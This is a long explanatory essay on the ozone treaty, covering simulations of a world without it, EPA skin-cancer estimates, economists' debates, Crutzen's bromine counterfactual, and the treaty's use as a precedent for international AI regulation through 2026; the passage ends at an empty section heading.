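Governments limited CFCs, so nobody can observe how much damage unlimited use would have done. Atmospheric scientists estimate it with "world-avoided" simulations, which model the atmosphere as it would have been without the treaty. The results can support reading the ozone case as either successful regulation or a narrow escape, since they show both how much the treaty may have achieved and how severe the damage could have been.

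### How a world-avoided simulation works

Researchers first assume how fast emissions of CFCs and related gases would have grown without the treaty. From those emissions and each gas's lifetime, they calculate how much would have built up in the air, using the same kind of budget as the one described earlier. They then work out how much chlorine and bromine the gases would have released in the stratosphere, how much ozone that would have destroyed, and how much more ultraviolet light would have reached the ground.

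Models differ mainly in how they treat the weather. In a fully coupled model, chemistry, sunlight and winds affect one another. Ozone loss cools the stratosphere, which changes the winds and where they carry ozone and chlorine. A chemical transport model takes its winds and temperatures from records of real weather. It can reproduce a particular winter well, but it leaves out the effect of ozone loss on the weather, so it is less useful for the distant future.

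The studies also use different baselines. Some compare the simulated world with the atmosphere of 1980, before most of the damage, and others compare it with the world under the treaty. The second comparison gives a smaller estimate of ozone loss, because some ozone was lost even with the treaty.

### Two thirds of the ozone gone by 2065

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) reports the best-known simulation, which used a fully coupled model and assumed that production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3 per cent a year. Compared with 1980, the world would have lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. If the starting level was a typical 300 Dobson units, the 67 per cent loss would have left a global average of about 100 units, less than half the 220 that mark the edge of the ozone hole. Severe losses near the poles would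 have lasted all year. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn would have more than doubled at middle latitudes in the northern summer.

Over the tropics, ozone in the lower stratosphere would have held steady until about 2053 and then fallen almost to zero within five years. In the simulation, tropical air rose faster as the circulation changed, and rising air expands and cools. Eventually the air became cold enough for chlorine to destroy ozone through reactions on particles, as it does over Antarctica. Extending the earlier trend would not have predicted this collapse, but it came after decades of heavy losses elsewhere, which would have been earlier signs of trouble.

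### What the treaty had prevented by 2013

In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (2015), Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues used a chemical transport model to calculate what the ozone layer would have been like by 2013 without the treaty.

Chipperfield and his colleagues found that without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40 per cent larger and the loss over northern middle latitudes would have more than doubled, to about 15 per cent. In the weather conditions of 2011, a deep hole would also have opened over the Arctic, with ozone below 120 Dobson units. Paul Crutzen had feared such a northern hole if the discovery at Halley had come much later.

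These figures are more reliable than those for 2065 because they are based on observed weather and only about 25 years of hypothetical emissions. They are still alarming, since an Arctic hole would have been much closer to large populations than the Antarctic one.

### Damage to plants and extra warming

CFCs are strong greenhouse gases, so continued use would also have warmed the climate. In *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (2021), Paul Young of Lancaster University and his colleagues studied a further effect. Ultraviolet light damages plants, which then take up less carbon dioxide. They linked models of ozone loss, climate, plant damage and the carbon cycle, again assuming that CFC use grew by 3 per cent a year.

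By the end of the century, plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon. The air would have contained an extra 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide, enough to add 0.5 to 1.0 °C of warming. The ranges are wide because the team tried several assumptions about how strongly ultraviolet light slows plant growth. Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the total extra warming at 2.5 °C, so most of it would have come from other effects, chiefly heat trapped by the CFCs themselves.

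### Where the figure of 443 million skin cancers comes from

The most quoted health estimate is that the treaty will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer in the United States. It comes from EPA's *Updating the Atmospheric and Health Effects Framework Model* (2020) and covers the whole lives of people in the United States born between 1890 and 2100, some of whom would live until almost 2200. EPA also published a count of cases prevented by 2100, which is less than a quarter as large.

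| Prevented in the United States | 1980–2100 | Lifetimes of people born 1890–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All skin cancers | 104 million | 443 million |
| Melanoma only | 3 million | 11 million |
| Deaths from skin cancer | 550,000 | 2.3 million |
| Cataracts | 15 million | 63 million |

Nearly all the cancers are basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas, which are fatal far less often than melanoma. Both columns compare the strengthened treaty with a world in which emissions grew throughout the century.

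EPA did not simulate the atmosphere in the way Newman and colleagues did. It measured how much ozone fell for each unit of added chlorine and bromine between 1980 and 1990, and extended that line:

ozone in year t = ozone in 1980 + slope × (chlorine in year t − chlorine in 1980)

Here "chlorine" includes bromine, weighted for its greater effect. Ozone falls as chlorine rises, at a rate that varies with month and latitude. In its model, EPA did not let ozone fall below 100 units, a limit it called arbitrary. It then calculated how much ultraviolet light people in each county would receive over their lives, and applied known relationships between exposure and disease.

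The model works reasonably well for conditions close to today's. For the years around 2010, its estimate is 70,000 melanoma cases a year in the United States, compared with 63,000 in health records. But in the simulation without controls, summer ozone falls rapidly towards the 100-unit limit after 2065, and the EPA says it has no confidence in results from such "catastrophic conditions". Julia Lee-Taylor, an atmospheric scientist who worked on the estimate, said ultraviolet light would have tripled by 2080, after which the health calculations "start to break down", according to CTV News' *International treaty signed in 1987 to save ozone layer*.

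More than three quarters of the 443 million cases would occur after 2100, when the model is least reliable. The total falls to 377 million if EPA gives Americans of Asian, Native or mixed background the lower cancer rates of people with dark skin.

EPA also assumed that people would spend as much time in the sun as before, which is hard to believe if ultraviolet light had tripled. Many people would have covered up or stayed indoors, which would have prevented some cancers but been a serious loss in itself. The 104 million figure is therefore the better one to quote, though even that is probably too high as a forecast of actual illness. But it covers only one country and leaves out harm to crops, ecosystems and the immune system.

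### Testing the assumption of steady growth

Every figure for the later part of the century depends on how fast emissions would have grown. A rate of 3 per cent a year was not extreme by the standards of the 1980s, as the main manufacturers' combined output of CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113 grew by about 3.6 per cent a year from 1980 to 1985. But output of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main gases, was still lower in 1985 than in 1974, because shoppers and a few governments had turned against spray cans. At 3 per cent a year, production would double about every 23 years and be ten times as high in 2065 as in 1987. The doubtful assumption is that this growth would have continued uninterrupted for so long.

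A rough calculation shows how much this matters for a gas with a lifetime of 100 years, like CFC-12. It assumes that in 1985 the air held 17 times that year's emissions, which is about right for the two main CFCs. The budget equation then gives these amounts, as multiples of the 1985 amount.

| Emissions after 1985 | In the air in 2011 | In the air in 2065 |
|---|---|---|
| Grow by 3% a year | 2.8 | 15.6 |
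| Grow by 1% a year | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| Stay constant | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Grow by 3% a year until 2011, then stop | 2.8 | 1.6 |

The assumed growth rate makes only a moderate difference by 2011, which is another reason to trust the estimates for 2013. By 2065, steady growth gives more than four times as much gas as constant emissions, so the simulated world of 2065 is mostly a result of the assumed growth.

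The last row better shows the effect of waiting. In this scenario, governments did nothing until the first Arctic ozone hole in 2011 and then ended all emissions immediately. An immediate end is far too optimistic, because old refrigerators and foams would have kept leaking. Even so, the amount of gas in the air would not have returned to its 1985 level until about 2115.

Young and colleagues, quoted in Mongabay's *In saving the ozone layer we avoided even more intense global warming* (2021), suggest using the ozone case to study a "delay or dilution" of global policy. Such a study would be more informative than another simulation in which nobody ever acts.

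### Did national self-interest cause the early cuts?

In the simulations, the treaty accounts for the whole difference between growing emissions and what actually happened. Some economists think countries would have made many of the early cuts anyway.

Economists call the ozone layer a pure public good, because everyone benefits from protecting it, whoever pays. Even without a treaty, a country may pay for some protection if its own benefit is large enough. Under Nash behaviour, each country does what is best for itself, given what the others do. *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) tested this theory against the cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s and concluded that it fitted. Richer countries had cut more, as the theory predicts. An earlier version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1994),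 said that the treaty "may be more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found a serious problem with Murdoch and Sandler's data. Many of the emission figures were estimates used to fill gaps, and they showed larger cuts than countries had reported to UNEP. The method of filling the gaps also seemed to have created the link between income and cuts. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the UNEP figures, the pattern they had found did not hold up.

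Murdoch and Sandler replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* (2009) that they had used the figures available to policymakers at the time, and that a test of policymakers' choices should use what policymakers knew. This is a fair point about what governments believed other countries were doing, but it only weakly supports using the figures to measure how much each country actually cut, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

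World output of the two main CFCs was still rising in 1987, so any overall reduction came after governments had negotiated the treaty. Companies and officials who expected binding limits had good reason to start cutting early, so early cuts are poor evidence that the same cuts would have happened without a treaty. The study also covers only the first reductions and cannot explain the phase-out that governments agreed on later.

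*Why cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) examined countries' decisions to ratify the treaty and rejected the hypothesis that they were free riding, or leaving others to bear the cost. This fits the view that joining was in each country's own interest. But the treaty's trade limits were designed to give countries that interest, and the result does not show what they would have done without those limits.

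### The American interest in acting alone

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, drawing on the economist Scott Barrett, argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States would have gained from the cuts the treaty required even if no other country had made them. EPA's estimates had shown the same. The agency and the President's Council of Economic Advisers had both forecast more than five million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165 if ozone depletion continued.

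Sunstein concludes that the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does best by not cooperating, although all would gain if everyone cooperated. In his view, this explains why many countries cut their emissions earlier and further than the treaty required. Sunstein notes that Barrett puts more weight on enforcement and on the risk that production would move to countries outside the treaty.

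Critics doubt that governments follow such calculations so closely. Daniel Magraw questioned the use of cost-benefit analysis in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008), and the editors of a 2008 reprint of Sunstein's article report that he considered it unreliable. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* objects that a country's total costs and benefits do not always determine its policy, because the people who would lose from a rule may be better organised than the many who would gain.

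The history gives the critics considerable support. The United States already had an interest in protecting the ozone layer before 1986, yet its government dropped a plan for a cap in the early 1980s. According to Sunstein, American delegates said in 1982 that they would not have banned CFC sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. European governments also had an interest in preventing skin cancer, but they resisted limits for years, partly because British CFC exports were valuable. Self-interest can explain why the United States wanted strong controls once officials had accepted the forecasts, but it does not show that they would have accepted the forecasts in time or that other large producers would have followed.

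Cuts by a few rich countries would also have been too small. In EPA's model, even the original 1987 treaty does not save the ozone layer. Ultraviolet light rises more slowly than without controls, but probably reaches similar levels about 40 years later. For the ozone layer to recover, almost every country would have had to make voluntary cuts well beyond those in the 1987 treaty.

### How likely was a world without controls?

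It is still very unlikely that governments would have let CFC use grow until 2065. In 1988, a measured ozone loss of about 2 or 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere was enough to make DuPont give up CFCs. Without controls, the loss there would have reached about 15 per cent by 2013, with a hole over the Arctic in some years. Substitutes would have been no harder to develop than they actually were. Young himself hoped that "we never would have reached the catastrophic world as we simulated", as quoted in Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming* (2021).

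It is harder to estimate how much later governments would have acted, because that depends on politics, which no atmospheric model includes. Richard Stolarski, who worked on Newman's simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work so well, but had been "pretty naive about the politics".

The simulations are strong evidence of how dangerous continued growth would have been, but they do not estimate how likely it was. Saying that the treaty saved two thirds of the ozone layer wrongly implies that this loss was the likely alternative. A later or weaker agreement was more likely, and it would have left much more chlorine in the stratosphere for most of the twenty-first century.

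## From 1995: What if industry had used bromine instead of chlorine

The simulations of a world without the treaty start from the products that industry actually sold. In his Nobel lecture of 8 December 1995, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, Paul Crutzen asked what would have happened if those products had contained bromine instead of chlorine. He pointed out that chlorine can open an ozone hole only after reactions on cold particles have freed it from its reservoir gases, whereas bromine needs no particles because reactions between gases in sunlight keep most of it active. He therefore considered bromine almost a hundred times as dangerous to ozone as chlorine, atom for atom.

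Crutzen concluded that if the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, the world would have faced "a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and at all seasons during the 1970s". It would probably have appeared before chemists knew enough to identify the problem or could make the critical measurements. He thought the same would have happened if chlorine had behaved more like bromine. Nobody had worried about releasing either element before 1974, so he could only conclude that "we have been extremely lucky". He kept the passage when he updated the lecture for a book in 2016.

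His argument combines a claim about chemistry, which other scientists have studied closely, with a claim about industrial history, which has had much less attention.

### Why bromine stays active

Away from the poles, only a few per cent of the chlorine in the lower stratosphere is usually in a form that attacks ozone, according to *Reformulating the bromine alpha factor and equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC)* (Klobas, Weisenstein and colleagues, 2020). The rest is in the reservoir gases. Chlorine forms one of these by taking hydrogen from methane, but bromine binds hydrogen too weakly to do this. Bromine's reservoir gases are also less stable, so they soon release the bromine.

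If half the bromine is active but only 2 per cent of the chlorine, a bromine atom is 25 times as likely as a chlorine atom to be destroying ozone at any moment. It also destroys more ozone while active.

Steven Wofsy, Michael McElroy and Yuk Ling Yung published the first study of bromine and ozone in 1975, a year after the warning about CFCs. Yung returned to the subject with Robert Watson and two others in *Atmospheric Bromine and Ozone Perturbations in the Lower Stratosphere* (1980). Their most important finding was that bromine and chlorine destroy ozone more efficiently together:

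Br + O3 → BrO + O2

Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

BrO + ClO → Br + Cl + O2

The net result is:

2 O3 → 3 O2

Unlike the basic chlorine cycle, this one does not need free oxygen atoms, so it works well in the lower stratosphere. In the 1980 model, 20 parts per trillion of bromine reduced total ozone by 2.4 per cent. It also made the eventual loss from CFCs, at 1973 emission rates, 1.1 to 1.2 times as large. Crutzen was one of the paper's two referees, so he had known about the danger for about 16 years when he gave his lecture.

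Later research supports the general point. Klobas and colleagues write that bromine is about a hundred times scarcer than chlorine in the stratosphere, yet the two account for similar shares of the ozone loss in the lower stratosphere.

### Why estimates range from 33 to almost 100

Scientists express the strength of bromine as a ratio:

weight of bromine = ozone lost per added bromine atom ÷ ozone lost per added chlorine atom

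The ratio of ozone destroyed per bromine atom to ozone destroyed per chlorine atom depends at least as much on the state of the chlorine as on the bromine. It is high where most chlorine is inactive, because an extra chlorine atom destroys little ozone there, and lower where particles have already activated the chlorine.

Crutzen cites the 1975 paper for his figure of "almost a hundred", which fits the conditions that favour bromine most. Klobas and colleagues likewise write that bromine can be up to a hundred times as likely as chlorine to be active, depending on the surroundings. The ratio tends to be highest in the lower stratosphere, since more of the chlorine is active higher up.

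The figure of 45 is an average for the whole ozone layer. Daniel, Solomon and colleagues (1999), in *Stratospheric ozone destruction*, calculated it for global ozone loss with a two-dimensional model, which represents latitude and height but not longitude. Fairly large changes to the model's air movement and particle chemistry altered the result by less than 15 per cent.

More recent global averages are higher. Klobas and colleagues cite an estimate of 64 for the atmosphere of 2006. Their own model gave 67 for the same year with the same reaction rates, and 74 with rates a review panel updated in 2015. Most current estimates lie between 60 and 65, which is why the standard formulas use a weight of about 60.

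The lowest figures are for the ozone hole. *Bromine-chlorine coupling in the Antarctic Ozone Hole* modelled a parcel of air at an altitude of about 20 km from August to November, with various amounts of chlorine and bromine. Bromine's weight ranged from 33 to 55. Clouds had already activated the chlorine, so bromine had less of an advantage. When the model contained less bromine, chlorine made up much of the difference by destroying more ozone.

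These figures are therefore largely compatible. A weight of almost 100 is reasonable for some parts of the stratosphere, but too high for the ozone layer as a whole.

The treaty gives halon-1301 an ozone-depleting potential of only 10, partly because that measure compares gases by the tonne rather than by the atom. A molecule of halon-1301 has one bromine atom and is slightly heavier than a molecule of CFC-11, which has three chlorine atoms. If a bromine atom destroys 60 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom, and the two gases last equally long, a tonne of halon-1301 would destroy about 18 times as much ozone as a tonne of CFC-11. The rest of the gap comes from the lower estimates of the 1980s.

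### An illustration with the CFCs of the mid-1970s

The standard measure of the threat to ozone adds the two elements together:

equivalent chlorine = chlorine + 60 × bromine

The full calculation also accounts for how much of each gas has broken down and how long the air has been in the stratosphere. The one here leaves out both, so it is only an illustration.

In the mid-1970s the air held roughly 115 parts per trillion of CFC-11, more than twice what James Lovelock had measured over the Atlantic a few years before, and roughly 200 parts per trillion of CFC-12. Each CFC-11 molecule has three chlorine atoms and each CFC-12 molecule has two, so together they contained about 0.75 parts per billion of chlorine. In the table, some or all of those atoms are replaced with bromine.

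| Atoms replaced | Chlorine (ppb) | Bromine (ppb) | Equivalent chlorine (ppb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.0375 | 3.0 |
| All | 0 | 0.75 | 45 |

The Antarctic ozone hole appeared in the late 1970s, according to *Stratospheric ozone depletion and future levels of atmospheric chlorine and bromine* (Prather and Watson, 1990). The Antarctic stratosphere then held about 2 parts per billion of equivalent chlorine from all sources, and the level later peaked at about 4. Replacing 5 per cent of the chlorine atoms in CFCs with bromine would thus have taken the CFCs alone past 2 parts per billion.

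Other gases would have added to this. Yang and colleagues report in *How sensitive is the recovery of stratospheric ozone?* that natural methyl chloride supplies about 0.6 parts per billion of chlorine, and Lovelock's measurements of carbon tetrachloride imply about 0.3 more. With these included, the 5 per cent case comes close to the real peak. The same sum for the real atmosphere gives about 1.6, plus a contribution from natural bromine. That is close enough to 2 to suggest that the shortcut works.

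The hole would also have come earlier. Production of the two CFCs grew sixfold between 1960 and 1973, or nearly 15 per cent a year, and the amount of a long-lived gas in the air grows at about the same rate as its emissions. The 5 per cent mixture is about four times as destructive as the real one, so it would have reached any given level of threat about ten years sooner, or about seven with the lowest Antarctic weight, 33. The hole would then have appeared around 1970.

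Completely replacing chlorine with bromine would have brought the date forward by about 30 years, to the late 1940s. That date is only a rough guide because growth before 1960 was so uneven, but it is earlier than when ozone measurements began at Halley.

An earlier Antarctic hole would still have been much more limited than a hole "everywhere and at all seasons". The 5 per cent case adds 37.5 parts per trillion of bromine. If the 1980 result scales in proportion, that would have reduced global ozone by about 4.5 per cent, which is serious but not catastrophic.

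The all-bromine figure of 45 parts per billion is more than ten times the real peak. It is also about twice what CFCs alone would have reached by 2065 if their emissions had grown by 3 per cent a year from 1985. Newman and colleagues simulated similar growth and found that two thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. Crutzen's description is therefore plausible if bromine had completely replaced chlorine.

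But no one appears to have simulated his scenario. Klobas and colleagues came closest. They modelled an imaginary version of CFC-11 that had bromine in place of chlorine but moved and broke down exactly as CFC-11 does. They wanted to measure how strongly bromine destroys ozone compared with chlorine under nearly normal conditions, so they added so little of the compound that ozone changed by less than 1 per cent.

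That weight may not apply to 20 or 40 times the natural amount of bromine. With less chlorine in the air, bromine monoxide would have had less to react with in the cycle described above. But it can also react with other common fragments and with itself, and the rate of its reaction with itself rises with the square of its concentration. Without a proper simulation, it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

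### Why industry chose chlorine

Bromine compounds could do some of the same jobs as CFCs, and companies sold several of them. The table compares them with the two main CFCs.

| Compound | Formula | Boiling point | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | CCl2F2 | −30 °C | Refrigerators, car air conditioners, spray cans |
| CFC-11 | CCl3F | 24 °C | Foams, spray cans |
| Halon-1301 | CBrF3 | −58 °C | Fixed fire protection; also a refrigerant, R-13B1 |
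| Halon-1201 | CHBrF2 | −15 °C | Refrigerant and fire extinguishers |
| Halon-1211 | CBrClF2 | −4 °C | Fire extinguishers |

DuPont even sold Halon-1301 under Freon, its brand name for CFCs. The compound does not burn, and its US workplace exposure limit is 1,000 parts per million, the same as for CFC-12. So neither toxicity nor flammability ruled out bromine altogether.

Boiling point was more of an obstacle. A refrigerant has to evaporate and condense at convenient temperatures and pressures, and heavy bromine atoms raise the boiling point. CFC-12 with both chlorine atoms replaced by bromine boils at about 23 °C, too high for an ordinary refrigerator. CFC-11 with all three replaced boils above 100 °C and would be useless as a propellant. Chemists could lower the boiling point by using more fluorine and only one bromine atom, as in halon-1301, but none of the bromine compounds in the table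 matches CFC-12 closely.

Industry probably chose chlorine over bromine mainly because it was cheaper. Seawater contains nearly 300 times as much chlorine as bromine by weight. Manufacturers also use chlorine to extract bromine from brine, so bromine can hardly become cheaper than chlorine. A bromine atom weighs more than twice as much as a chlorine atom, so a company buying by the tonne gets fewer than half as many atoms. An expensive propellant made no commercial sense in a spray can that customers emptied and threw away.

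Complete replacement was therefore never likely. A share of 5 per cent is easier to imagine, since one moderately large use would have been enough. In the United States in 1973, that share equalled about half of the CFCs used in foams. If bromine had offered an advantage in foams, such as fire resistance, manufacturers might have paid for it without suspecting any harm to the ozone layer.

Fire protection was the use that clearly justified bromine's price. Bromine atoms repeatedly interrupt the chain of reactions that keeps a flame burning, much as they repeatedly destroy ozone. Halons put out fires without soaking or corroding electronic equipment, which made them valuable in computer rooms and aircraft.

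Industry therefore did release some long-lived bromine, though much less than in Crutzen's scenario. Halons were a small business compared with CFCs, and most of each year's output stayed sealed in cylinders. *A Net Sink For Atmospheric CH3Br In The East Pacific Ocean* (1995) put the total organic bromine in the lower atmosphere at about 20 parts per trillion, half of it from methyl bromide, which has both natural and industrial sources. Even the 5 per cent case would have added nearly twice that total two decades earlier.

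The cylinders also delayed the effect of the ban. Developed countries stopped making halons in 1994, but the amount in the air did not peak until some time between 2004 and 2008, according to the measurements described in *Bromine compounds* (2015).

### How shorter lifetimes change the result

Many of the bromine compounds would have broken down sooner than CFCs, although the illustration assumed they would last as long. Carbon-bromine bonds are weaker than carbon-chlorine bonds, so lower-energy ultraviolet light can break them, and some of that light reaches the lower atmosphere. Halon-1211 lasts about 16 years, compared with about 100 for CFC-12. Methyl bromide, which also reacts with hydroxyl and dissolves in the sea, lasts less than a year.

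If emissions E grow at a steady rate g, the amount of a gas in the air, B, settles into a fixed proportion to them:

B = E ÷ (g + 1/τ)

Here τ is again the lifetime of the gas. With growth of about 14 per cent a year, compounded continuously, g is much larger than 1/τ for any long-lived gas. Most of the gas in the air was therefore emitted recently, so a shorter lifetime makes less difference than one might expect. The table applies the formula to equal numbers of emitted atoms, with bromine weighted by 60.

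| Gas | Lifetime in years | Amount in the air, CFC-12 = 100 | Threat to ozone, CFC-12 = 1 | Left 30 years after emissions end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 74% |
| Halon-1301 | 72 | 97 | 58 | 66% |
| Halon-1211 | 16 | 74 | 44 | 15% |
| Methyl bromide | 0.8 | 11 | 6 | Almost none |

A lifetime of 16 years would have reduced the danger by only about a quarter while the industry was growing. Even methyl bromide would have been several times as harmful as CFC-12.

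For a more realistic scenario that includes these corrections, suppose industry had sold halon-1211 in place of every molecule of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Halon-1211 has only one bromine atom per molecule and a shorter lifetime, so the air of the mid-1970s would have held about 0.23 parts per billion of bromine, equivalent to about 14 parts per billion of chlorine. That is less than a third of the original 45, but still more than three times the worst level the Antarctic stratosphere has reached.

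Shorter lifetimes would have made much more difference after a ban. Thirty years after the last emissions, about 15 per cent of the halon-1211 would remain, compared with 74 per cent of the CFC-12. Halon-1211 would have caused greater ozone loss than actually occurred, but the loss would have ended sooner. Halon-1301 would have combined bromine's greater power to destroy ozone with a lifetime close to that of CFCs.

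### Would anyone have found the cause in time?

Crutzen's last claim was that the ozone loss would probably have happened before chemists could identify it. The part about chemists lacking the knowledge is well supported, since the work on nitrogen oxides, chlorine and bromine all dates from 1970 or later.

Measurement would have been less of a problem in the bromine scenario than he suggested. A loss of tens of per cent over Europe would have been obvious in the long ozone record from Arosa. Scientists might well have known that the ozone layer was thinning without knowing why. To find the cause, they would have had to detect traces of an industrial gas in air around the world, which became practical only with Lovelock's detector.

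Banning the compounds after an early disaster would have cost much less, because the industry was still small in 1960 and far fewer products depended on it. But people would have had to live with the damage while scientists searched for the cause, and nobody can say how many years that would have taken.

### How the story changed as it spread

Journalism brought Crutzen's argument to a wider public. When NASA released the simulation that ends in 2065, Bradford Plumer asked in The New Republic's *What The Ozone Scare Can--and Can't--teach Us* what would have happened if companies had used bromine-based compounds since the 1920s. He thought, much as Crutzen had, that much of the ozone layer would have been gone by the time Crutzen and his colleagues made their discovery.

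A later article by Plumer in the same magazine added that DuPont had chosen chlorine. Mother Jones' *Our Lucky Ozone Escape* (2010) quotes it as saying that the company did so "as luck would have it", when the two elements seemed interchangeable. It also credits Crutzen with the figure of 45, but his lecture gives almost a hundred. The figure of 45 matches the 1999 calculation by Daniel and colleagues. Mother Jones called DuPont's decision a matter of chance and compared it with that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly dismissed a warning of an American missile attack as a computer error.

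The comparison with Petrov is misleading. He faced a choice between two actions and knew what was at stake. The chemists who identified CFCs as refrigerants worked for General Motors, not DuPont, and had practical reasons to prefer chlorine. After the reader Daryl Cobranchi pointed out that chlorine was cheaper, Mother Jones added a footnote saying the luck was that chlorine happened to cost less.

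People who write about catastrophic risks have circulated a related claim about what would have happened if industry had started using CFCs earlier. *Is this true*, a discussion of the claim on the web forum LessWrong, includes an objection that also applies to bromine. Outside Antarctica, sunlight keeps making new ozone, so the layer would have settled at a lower level instead of disappearing.

Popular versions of Crutzen's argument mostly leave out its other half, that chlorine might have behaved more like bromine. Industry would still have chosen chlorine because it was cheap, and made the same products, so chlorine's price doesn't answer his point. Industry had good reasons for choosing chlorine, but they were unrelated to ozone, and when General Motors patented CFCs, no one knew how chlorine behaved in the stratosphere or had thought to ask.

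## 2021 to 2026: The treaty as a precedent for rules on AI

People who want international limits on AI often cite the Montreal Protocol to show that such limits are possible. Some also treat it as a reason to expect that governments will agree to them.

### Who cites the treaty, and for what

In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, gave its annual award to Susan Solomon, Stephen Andersen and the late Joseph Farman. The award, worth $50,000 to each winner, is for people who helped safeguard humanity and got little credit for it. Stanislav Petrov was an earlier winner. The institute presented its interview with Solomon and Andersen as a source of lessons for climate change and "other global catastrophic risks".

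*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for an international laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Member states would stop everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computation, initially 10^24 arithmetic operations. The paper also cites the secrecy of the Manhattan Project and a trade agreement that it credits with helping poorer countries obtain medicines. It concludes that countries facing comparable risks have united to restrict dangerous technologies. Each precedent supports part of the plan, but in none of them did governments give an international body a monopoly on developing a commercial technology, and the paper does not address whether they would agree to do so.

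The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of technology, is more optimistic. Its newsletter *From Ozone to AI* said that "when we see a crisis clearly, we can solve it". The newsletter promoted a podcast interview with Solomon, in which one of the hosts called the ozone story "kind of a blueprint". The episode's web page, *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), says that all 198 UN member nations came together in Montreal to sign the treaty. In fact, only 24 states and the European Economic Community signed it there.

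Solomon was more cautious. In the interview, Your Undivided Attention's *The Crisis That United Humanity*, she attributed the success to three conditions: the danger was personal, because people feared cancer; it was perceptible, because anyone could see on a graph that ozone was falling; and there were practical alternatives. She doubted that AI companies would behave as the chemical companies had, because they see enormous amounts of money to be made. She thought the public would have to demand change, as American shoppers had by giving up spray cans.

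### Possible or likely?

The modest claim is that governments can agree on global limits, and the strong one is that they probably will. Aaron Scher makes the modest claim in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He told his audience that the measures in his draft treaty "have been done before to some extent", but warned them not to conclude that it would be easy.

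A single success refutes the claim that governments can never restrict a profitable technology, but it is little evidence of how often they succeed. Estimating that would require a list of attempts that included the failures. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) provide part of such a list in *Governing dual-use technologies*. They studied five arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the export of military technology, and describe violations or obstruction under every one. For example, the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons, and in 2023 Russia stopped allowing inspections under a nuclear treaty with the United States. Even this record is too favourable, because it leaves out the cases where governments never reached an agreement.

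Chatham House also doubts the strong claim, writing that lasting regimes rarely come from foresight alone. It cites the nuclear safety rules that followed the Chernobyl disaster. The ozone treaty is a partial exception, since governments would probably have agreed on something based on the forecasts. Because the treaty is unusual in this way, it gives little reason to expect the same again.

Several prominent calls for global rules in 2026, including that of Robinson and Üzümcü, relied on other precedents. Andrea Miotti, one of the three who proposed MAGIC, now runs the campaign group ControlAI. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) compares a ban with nuclear non-proliferation and does not mention ozone. Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in military value than CFCs are, but the record of non-proliferation is less encouraging, since nine countries have nuclear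 weapons and almost nobody still makes CFCs for use in products.

### The rules on AI in December 2026

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system may be. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of the most powerful models but does not cap what those models can do. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for AI development to be paced and coordinated. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but asked for practical solutions. The same month, Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, urged international legal efforts to regulate AI.

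The main American commitments are voluntary. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

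Whether the United States also has a licensing system is in dispute. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which the government can examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis in October called the result licensing in practice. That seems fair, since a company that expects an order to withdraw a model will want the government's approval before it releases anything.

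A stricter proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, has not become law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

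AI regulation is now roughly where ozone regulation was in 1980, when a few governments had their own, differing rules and nobody had started drafting a convention.

### Was ozone an unusually easy problem?

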